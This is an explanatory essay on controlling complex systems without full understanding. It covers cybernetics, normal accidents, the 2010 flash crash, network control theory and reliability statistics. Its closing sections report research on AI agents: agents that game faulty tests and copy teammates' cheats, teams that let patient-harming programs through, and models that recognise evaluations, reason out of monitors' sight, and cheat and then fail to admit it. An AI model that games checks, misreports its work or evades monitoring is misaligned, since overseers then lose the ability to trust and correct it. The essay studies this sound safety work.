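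Engineers simplify when they design a bridge from girders and ignore the atoms. An economist might go much further and reduce an economy to two states, boom and slump, each of which leads to the other. Such a simplification merges many states into one, and it works if the merged states behave alike for the purpose at hand, as frost and a cold wind do for an office heater. If frost were merged with mild weather, the heater could not keep the office at the right temperature. *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield's modern commentary on the 1970 paper, lists chaotic dynamics among the discoveries that showed how inherently difficult prediction is, which is a further reason not to wait for a full account of a system before trying to control it.

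According to Ashby, a large system is usually hard to regulate because of the variety of the disturbances, which tends to grow with size, rather than because of size itself. If the regulator has too few responses, people can lower their standards or build a more capable regulator. When neither is possible, their only hope is to discover a constraint that makes the disturbances less varied than they look. For example, four pumps that can each work or fail have 16 possible patterns of failure, but if they all depend on one fuse and never fail for any other reason, only two patterns occur. Learning about the fuse adds only a little understanding of the system, but it may make an impossible task easy.

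Stafford Beer, who ran a research group at the British company United Steel, applied these ideas to management. His first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), separates simple and complex systems, which people can in principle know and predict, from "exceedingly complex" ones. His examples of exceedingly complex systems were the economy, the brain and the company, and he thought nobody would ever fully describe a country's economy. *The Cybernetic Brain*, a history of British cybernetics, quotes him as saying that for such systems "no analytic model can possibly be adequate".

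Beer's remedy was to keep the inadequate model and continually correct it against its own record. If a model predicts 100 tons of steel and the mill produces 80, the manager can multiply the next prediction by 0.8. That number corrects for everything the model left out, as well as mistakes in the arithmetic, without explaining any of it. Beer said in 1960 that he had used the approach successfully for ten years. It should work well only while the causes of error stay the same from one day to the next.

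Beer wanted to go further and build a factory that would run itself. At the Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods, his team reduced conditions inside and outside the plant to 19 numerical inputs and then to 12 measures, which they took daily and plotted in an operations room. An adaptive machine was supposed to act as the factory's brain. Beer looked for a living system to use as that machine, since living systems adapt without anyone designing how. He fed iron filings to water fleas so that they would respond to magnets, but the water filled with tiny magnets and any organisation in the colony collapsed. He also tried single-celled *Euglena*, which tended to lie still, and a pond.

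*The Cybernetic Brain* reports that the cybernetic factory never got beyond simulation, and that human managers stood in for its brain. Beer's practice is some evidence that managers can work with a model they know to be wrong, provided they keep measuring its errors. But the people at Templeborough never handed over their decisions, so it is not evidence that a company can hand its decisions to something no one understands.

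### Waiting for the error

Correcting a forecast after it fails is a form of error-controlled regulation, in which the regulator reacts to a departure from the target rather than to its cause. Ashby's example is a water bath with a thermostat. The thermostat gets no signal that someone is about to put a cold flask in the water and acts only when the water has begun to cool.

This kind of regulation needs very little knowledge. A thermostat can warm a cold room whether the cause is frost, an open window or a fault in the boiler's timer. But it must be built on a correct assumption about which way its action pushes the temperature, since a thermostat wired backwards would cool a cold room further. The strength and timing of the correction also matter. Beer warned that machines with over-sensitive feedback begin to "hunt", swinging back and forth around the target.

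Conant and Ashby nevertheless called error control a primitive and demonstrably inferior method. They contrasted it with the way a cow keeps its blood warm. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat if the blood cools, but it normally acts only as a reserve. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body responds before any error occurs, so the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

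Error control has a mathematical limitation as well as practical ones. An error-controlled regulator receives information about disturbances only through their effect on the outcome. The steadier it holds the outcome, the less information it receives, and if the outcome never varied, it would receive none. Some error must therefore always remain, whereas a regulator that senses disturbances directly can in principle be perfect.

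Ashby did not think this ruled the method out, because many errors are harmless while they are small. An animal can get thirsty and still reach water in time. The method works if the correction arrives before the error does serious damage. The correction came too late on the Iberian grid in April 2025, and it might never come with Wiener's nuclear machine. When errors are sudden or irreversible, someone or something has to detect their causes in advance, which requires a better model than a thermostat has.

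### Who holds the model?

A controller needs a target result, a way to distinguish the conditions that call for different actions, and a reliable connection between those conditions and suitable actions. It may also need to revise that connection when circumstances change. Control does not require knowledge of how the system works, although that knowledge is often the best way to find out which conditions matter and what will happen in untried cases. Wiener's fourth premise, that people must understand a machine as fast as it performs, is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it comes closest to being true when problems develop quickly, are new and cannot be reversed.

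The knowledge can also be in the regulator rather than in any person. Ashby showed that whoever sets a perfect regulator's target has complete control of the outcome, because the regulator will achieve that target despite disturbances. The managers of an office with a good thermostat are in this position, so they control the temperature in Chin and colleagues' sense.

Their control has limits that the thermostat cannot remove. They can choose only among the targets it accepts, and if they pick the wrong one, it will produce the wrong result, as in Wiener's bottle factory. The law of requisite variety also applies to them. Ashby remarked that people commonly called Hitler's control over Germany total, but that by the law it "amounted to just 1 man-power". A person at the top of a large organisation can give only so many distinct instructions, and other people or machines must settle everything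 else.

The arrangement is also only as reliable as the regulator. When the regulator fails, it becomes another system that the managers have to control, this time without a model. They first need to find out that it has failed, which they cannot do if the fault is in the building's only thermometer. If each of 12 faults called for its own repair, they would then need 12 repairs and enough understanding to choose between them. But if one response, such as switching the heating off and sending everyone home, leads to the same acceptable result whatever the fault, they can use it without learning what went wrong. Such a response violates Ashby's assumption that no outcome appears twice in a column. Engineers rely on the same exception when they give an untrusted controller a verified backup.

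## What changes when many systems act on one another?

Suppose an office has a heater that switches on below 21 °C and a cooler that switches on above 19 °C, each with its own thermostat. At 20 °C both machines run at once, but the temperature barely changes, so the owner discovers the problem from the electricity bill. An engineer who took either machine apart would find nothing wrong, because the problem lies in how the two interact.

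Machines that act on one another become harder to predict as their number grows. Two machines form one pair, but ten form 45 and a thousand form 499,500, and some problems arise only when three or more parts act together. What each part does also depends on what the others have just done, so people can understand every part of a network without being able to predict what the network will do. Often no one person understands even all the parts. *Technology, Complexity, and Risk* (Burns and Machado, 2009) observes that different professions usually understand different parts of a power plant or an electricity system, and that poor communication between them makes failures likely.

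Engineers have traditionally avoided much of this trouble by keeping systems apart. In *The order of technology*, Kallinikos (2005) followed the sociologist Niklas Luhmann in arguing that technology is predictable because its designers pick out a few causes and effects and shield these from everything else. For example, a factory that keeps a stock of parts can carry on when a delivery is late. Linking separate systems removes some of this shielding, so trouble in one can spread to the others.

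### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. He attributed these accidents to the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of operations, in ways that people did not plan or cannot see. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.

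A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. If one part fails, others may fail too, and the operators may be unable to prevent it, but they can see what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments can surprise one another without causing the whole university to fail. A chemical plant is both complex and tightly coupled. It may use waste heat from a late stage of production to warm an earlier one, so a fault near the end of the process can cause another near the beginning.

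Perrow's argument runs as follows:

1. Parts of any system fail from time to time, and designers provide backups for the failures they foresee.
2. In a complex system, several small failures can combine in a way that the designers did not foresee.
3. The operators then cannot tell at once what is happening, or what their next action will do.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work it out.

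Perrow called the result a system accident. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book, explains that an accident is of this kind if the designers had not anticipated how the failures would interact. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they follow from how the system is built, though they may be very rare. Perrow compared them to death, which is normal for people although each person dies only once.

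Perrow's theory combines Weizenbaum's worry about tangled systems with Wiener's about fast ones. It holds that a tangled system is much less dangerous if people have time to untangle it. The owner of the office where the thermostats work against each other has a month until the next bill, while the operators of the Iberian grid had less than half a minute to act.

### The reply from high-reliability organisations

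Some organisations seem to have both of Perrow's properties yet rarely have a serious accident. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, members of a research group at Berkeley, argued this in 1991. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, named after their article, lists the three organisations the group had studied from the inside: the American air traffic control system, the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three did dangerous, fast and complicated work, and they were far more reliable than theories of organisation predicted.

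The researchers did not claim that anyone in these organisations understood everything. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same school, describes people who apply limited ideas to a system with unlimited connections and know that their simplifications misrepresent it. These organisations work with partial knowledge, as Ashby advised, but they also expect it to fail.

This dispute is hard to settle by counting accidents. Perrow's theory gives no date by which an accident must happen, so decades of safe operation do not refute it. The Berkeley group studied organisations that were already reliable, and could not learn from them how many others had tried similar methods and failed. Perrow also thought that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control's interactions simpler and its coupling looser, in which case his theory would predict its good record.

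Both sides therefore think that people can make a dangerous network safer by changing how it is organised, but they disagree about how far this can go. *Organizing for Reliability* reports that every organisation in the original project had taken many years to become so reliable. American law began to certify aircraft and license pilots in 1926, and by the mid-1930s people were only beginning to realise that air safety needed more work. A new kind of network has no such history to draw on, so it may not be able to copy these successes quickly.

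### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets had become networks of this kind by 2010, because trading programs at many firms were reacting to one another's orders. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate US trading in futures and shares.

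By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was already down about 2.5 per cent, partly because of worries about European government debt. Buyers were also becoming scarce for the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Standing offers to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares that it owned. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the group used human traders as well as several programs, had taken more than five hours.

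High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first buyers. Together they built up about 3,300 contracts, and they rarely hold more than three or four thousand. From 2:41 to 2:44 they reduced this holding by about 2,000. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, and the higher volume caused the fund's program to sell faster. The E-Mini fell about 3 per cent over the same four minutes. Other firms were buying the cheap futures and selling shares at the same time to profit from the difference in price, which spread the fall to the stock market.

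Then the high-frequency traders began trading contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume called for roughly 2,400 further sales, even though almost nobody was buying contracts to keep. The E-Mini dropped another 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds, and offers to buy it had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

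At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate that the contract reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising.

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp move in prices so that people could check what was happening. These people did not know whether their data were wrong or whether the exchanges would cancel the day's trades, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms stopped trading altogether. Orders to sell then met placeholder bids as low as a penny, which firms had posted only because the rules required them to always quote a price.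 Some orders to buy went through at $100,000 a share.

The main indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. By about 3:00 most prices were back to sensible levels, and the indices closed about 3 per cent down. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price.

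Each program followed a rule that is easy to understand. The fund's program sold a fixed share of the volume, while some of the others avoided holding too many contracts, some bought wherever the price was lower, and some stopped when prices moved too far. The fund's program would have been fairly harmless if high volume had meant that many people wanted to buy. That is usually a reasonable assumption, but the other programs made it false.

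### What people controlled before they understood it

The two agencies published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and their full report on 30 September, nearly five months after it. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was no one culprit. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the US Department of Justice brought criminal charges in April 2015 against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who had placed thousands of E-Mini orders just before the crash.

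The pause in Chicago required none of this knowledge, only a measure of the danger and a response that suited many possible causes. The agencies report that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during those five seconds. The timing is good evidence that the pause worked, though nobody can rerun the afternoon without it to check. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled all the trades that were 60 per cent or more off, for which they again needed to know the prices but not the cause. Two weeks after the crash, the chair of the SEC told Congress that the agency was arranging pauses in individual shares while it was still working out what had happened.

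But the trading firms' own pauses, which worked on the same principle, made things worse. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, so no one could trade at a foolish price in the meantime. When a firm paused by itself, it withdrew its bids while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Each firm's decision was prudent, and a regulator who looked at one firm's safeguard would probably have approved it. To see the danger, someone had to ask what would happen if most firms paused at once. That required knowing something about how the firms depended on one another, but not understanding any firm's program.

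### How many parts must a controller steer?

In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási asked how many nodes of a network a controller has to act on directly to steer all of them. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) explains how to find the answer from a map of the connections, without knowing their strengths.

The theory describes a network of N nodes by the equation

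dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the states of the nodes, A records how strongly each node affects the others, u lists the controller's signals, and B records where those signals enter. The network is controllable if some choice of signals can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. An ordinary test for this uses the numbers in A, which people seldom know. A network is structurally controllable if it passes the test for at least one choice of non-zero strengths, and it then passes for almost all such choices.

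To count the signals, draw each influence as an arrow and select as many arrows as possible, so that no two of them start at the same node and no two end at the same node. This selection is a maximum matching, and |M*| is the number of arrows in it. The smallest number of nodes that need their own signal, called driver nodes, is

N_D = max{N − |M*|, 1}

The driver nodes are the nodes that no selected arrow points to. If there are none, the controller still needs one signal, which is why the formula includes the 1.

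In a chain of four nodes, node 1 affects 2, 2 affects 3 and 3 affects 4. All three arrows can be in the matching because no two share a start or an end. The number of drivers is therefore 4 − 3 = 1, and a controller who acts on node 1 can steer the whole chain.

In a network where a hub affects three leaves, all three arrows start at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them, and the number of drivers is 4 − 1 = 3. The controller must act on the hub and on two of the leaves, because a signal sent through the hub reaches every leaf at once. If the leaves start at zero and the hub affects one of them twice as strongly as another, the first will always be at twice the level of the second, whatever the controller does to the hub. To move the two leaves in opposite directions, the controller has to act on one of them separately.

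*Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reports that driver nodes tend to avoid the hubs in both real and theoretical networks, which suggests that seizing a network's centre is a poor way to govern it. The paper also reports that dense, evenly connected networks need only a few drivers. It also cites Ashby's law, by which one signal cannot produce three independent responses.

The theory is mathematically sound, but its results are less useful than they seem. It requires an accurate map of the network, and Liu and Barabási mention estimates that the available maps cover less than 20 per cent of the possible interactions between human proteins. Small omissions can greatly change the number of drivers. Suppose that each node in the hub network also affects itself, as a warm room does when it loses heat faster the warmer it is. Each node now has an arrow that starts and ends at itself, all four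 of these arrows can be in the matching, and the number of drivers falls from three to one. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) makes this point about networks in general, and adds that the formula's single signal may have to be fed into every node, in which case a count of one does not make the network much easier to control.

The equation is also linear, which means that twice the push has twice the effect. Many systems behave roughly like this when they are close to equilibrium. Liu and Barabási give the example of a stick balanced on a palm, for which the linear equation works well while the stick is nearly upright but not once it has tipped over. Generators that disconnect at a certain voltage and trading firms that withdraw after a certain fall in price also don't respond linearly, and people most need to control a grid or a market when it reaches such thresholds.

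Finally, the theorem proves that suitable signals exist but does not specify them. A controller who knows only the map can learn where to apply signals, but would need the missing connection strengths to work out how strong the signals should be and when to send them. The signals might also take more energy than anyone has. However, most people don't need the ability to steer a network to any state they choose. The exchange in Chicago could not have moved the E-Mini to a price of its choice, but it only had to stop the price from falling.

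Liu and Barabási are optimistic about this. They accept that for most complex systems people lack an accurate map, the equations or the numbers to put in them, but argue that researchers can study control without waiting for a complete description. That seems right, as long as people don't mistake a count of driver nodes for a plan to control the system.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

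Groups of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with little human direction, are easier to study than the crash of 2010 because researchers can run the same group many times and change one rule between runs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with six leading commercial models, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in writing beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

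Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that merely produced the answer a test expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone.

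In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who later saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

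Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30 per cent of the other agents cheated where the planted honest agents said nothing, compared with 12 per cent where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This last comparison is weaker evidence because, apart from the planted cheater,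 cheating neighbours were not assigned at random. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. After one warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted in the record. Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

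The figure of 7 per cent was correct for one agent working alone but a very poor forecast for a team. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why labels matter, or they may simply learn a method that works, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats. The experiments give some support to both. They show what reduces cheating without settling which explanation is right, much as Ashby's experimenter could learn to steer a sealed box. But every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most cases, so the numbers may be quite different in ordinary work.

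### When nobody checks the whole

Agents in a team can also do harm when each keeps to its assigned job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, with every agent in a team running on the same Anthropic model. They tested five models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

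In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated no one else.

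Teams sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how a team of its copies would behave on another.

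Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass it on. Across the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after controlling for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to repair it. These results call for caution because another AI model judged the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to the outcome of each run. The link between these behaviours and the gap was also weaker in the news task.

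Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review one another's work, and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole. Two changes helped most: having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and putting one programmer in charge of safety with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, the written requirements alone raised the share of cases caught by 15 percentage points over an ordinary team, the safety lead alone by 26, and the two together by 32. The combination also did best in the news task, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap.

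The safety lead had to know what the finished program was for, run it, and be allowed to change it, but it did not have to understand how the other agents' models worked. This amounted to a control loop around the whole program, whereas previously each agent had one only around its own part. The Chicago exchange was similarly placed in 2010, because it could see the price and stop all traders at once. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, in small programming teams with a manager, whereas a market has no manager and nobody in it has the authority to rewrite other firms' programs.

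## Can monitoring take the place of understanding?

Monitoring a system means watching its behaviour for signs of trouble, without necessarily knowing how it works. The exchange in Chicago and the safety leads in the AI teams both relied on monitoring. If it is generally enough, the warnings of Wiener and Weizenbaum are much weaker. People could treat any system as a black box, as Ashby did, and rely on it as long as its record stayed good.

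### The argument from medicine and auditing

Doctors prescribed aspirin to relieve pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than fifty years and still don't know exactly why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that medicine should not hold diagnostic software to a standard of explanation that it doesn't apply to its own treatments.

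London wants regulators to measure a program's accuracy and restrict it to the tasks on which they have measured it. He rejects the view that the software, or the expert who relies on it, must also be able to show why a recommendation is reasonable, given the causes and general principles known in the field. Much of medicine would fail that test, he argues. Doctors' knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and some treatments that made good sense in theory proved useless or harmful in trials. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two programs for reading scans because no one can explain its results, it will miss more tumours.

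Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, draws a similar lesson from companies. Auditors use a firm's records to check who approved a payment and whether the firm followed its own procedures, without examining its accountants' brains. In the same way, Bryson would require a firm that builds or uses AI to record how it chose its data, what it tested and who decided to release the product. A court could then hold the firm responsible even if nobody could explain a particular output. This partly answers Weizenbaum, who feared that systems without authors would leave no one to blame.

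Both arguments show that people can reasonably rely on things they can't explain. But drugs and employees have advantages that many other black boxes lack.

Drug trials assign patients to treatments by chance, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The drug acts the same way in ordinary use as in the trial. A tablet sold ten years from now will contain the same molecule, and human bodies will hardly have changed. When a drug's target does change, past results are no longer a reliable guide to how well the drug works. Penicillin cured most staphylococcal infections in the early 1940s, but within about two decades most hospital strains resisted it.

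A manager knows a great deal about a new employee before the first day of work. The employee wants to be paid, fears disgrace and prison, and will understand an instruction to use common sense. Managers have this understanding because they are human themselves, which is close to what Rosenberg wrote about trust in conversation. A language model learns from human writing and may have picked up some of the same habits, but no one can say in advance which ones. Employees also make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand copies of one program may all misread the same form on the same morning.

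*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. That conclusion depends heavily on a doctor actually checking the program's output before acting on it.

### How much does a clean record prove?

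Suppose that a system has run n times without failing, and that every run has the same unknown probability of failure, p, whatever happened in the other runs. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A statistician working at the usual 95 per cent level rejects any value of p that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

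p ≈ 3/n

After a hundred clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one of them fails. Even one in a million may be too high, because a service that handles a hundred million requests a day would still fail a hundred times a day.

The same arithmetic applies to drugs. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand cases among a million later users. Regulators accept the risk partly because the harm occurs one patient at a time. They collect reports after approval and can withdraw a drug once a pattern appears, but this would not help if a failure did all its damage at once.

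Two papers published in 1993 worked out the consequences for software on which lives depend. Aviation authorities want any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule above, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand machines. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody can establish such reliability by testing.

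Having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can cover for another, does not remove the need for extensive testing. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs, which testers could confirm in an afternoon, both will fail together only once in a million runs, provided their failures are independent. But experiments have found that separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing directly that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single program is equally reliable. The same problem arises when one monitor backs up another. Two monitors that each miss one fault in a thousand will together miss just one in a million only if their misses are independent.

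Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after watching a system run cleanly. For an observer who starts with no other evidence, the chance that a system with t clean hours behind it will last another s hours comes out at

t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer can therefore be only 50 per cent confident that the next thousand will also pass without one. To be 95 per cent confident, the observer would need 19,000 hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as the record of similar programs or the quality of the developers' methods, could make up for the shortage of testing. Such evidence helps, but they did not think it could raise confidence from the levels that people can test to a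 billion hours.

Neither paper shows that flight software is unsafe. The software may be as good as its makers hope, but they could not have confirmed this through tests alone before the aircraft flew.

### Records that expire

The calculation also assumes that future runs will be like past ones. A medical case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015 shows how a very accurate program can make this assumption false by being put to use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One program produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients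 home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk. A neural network was more accurate and had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it, and the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

A proper trial of the program in use, unlike a test on old records, would have exposed the error, as London could argue, but some of the asthmatic patients might have died during the trial. A person who could read the rule and knew how hospitals treat asthma found the mistake without harming anyone.

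Test runs may also differ from one another or from the intended use. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports a warning from the AI company Anthropic that people draw harmful information out of a model gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Testing a model on a million single questions would reveal little about that danger. According to Anthropic, even the choice between multiple-choice and open-ended questions can change a safety score.

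Other systems change after they are tested. Dhar's *How can we control intelligent systems no one fully understands?* recounts how Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in March 2016 and quickly withdrew it after exchanges with Twitter users made it abusive within 24 hours. By then, any earlier tests no longer described how it behaved.

Finally, a system may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full exhaust controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory tests would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers had noticed by measuring emissions during normal driving.

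### AI systems that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers put that behaviour in deliberately. Large language models have come to identify possible tests without anyone programming them to. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors should pick up mistakes and unauthorised actions and strategies.

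AI agents do far more than people can review, so developers typically have a second AI model check an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. The second model reads quickly, but nobody fully understands it either, and if it resembles the model it monitors, the two may share blind spots.

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the means of overseeing AI might change. They warned that these means were likely to erode unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had measurements from the institute's own tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

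One such property is that models need to write down their reasoning. MGH's *The AI Black Box*, a hospital's guide to medical AI, distinguishes systems that must show their work to solve a problem from systems that do so only out of learned habit. Written reasoning is dependable evidence in the first case but may disappear in the second. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. As that limit rises, fewer tasks require a model to write down its reasoning.

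The same account reports that in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered whether it was being evaluated. It may still have behaved as usual in some or all of those runs, just as a shop assistant who suspects that a customer is an inspector may serve that customer like any other. But testers can no longer assume that the model acts as it would in ordinary use, so they have to measure any difference.

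*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures that Anthropic published for one of its models. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, signals inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three other recent models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Without that estimate, nobody knows how far to discount a good result.

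Anthropic concedes much of this. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's view that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. The company is trying to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from transcripts of real work. That should help, though it is also harder to tell whether a model has noticed it is being tested when the test is more realistic.

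Testers also cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five sometimes cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to how developers train and align their models.

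Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a modern version of the argument from a track record. The company thinks it very unlikely that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment in its models, meaning a general tendency to pursue ends their developers did not intend. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models. But the report lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, the record of earlier models is weak evidence about the next one.

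METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

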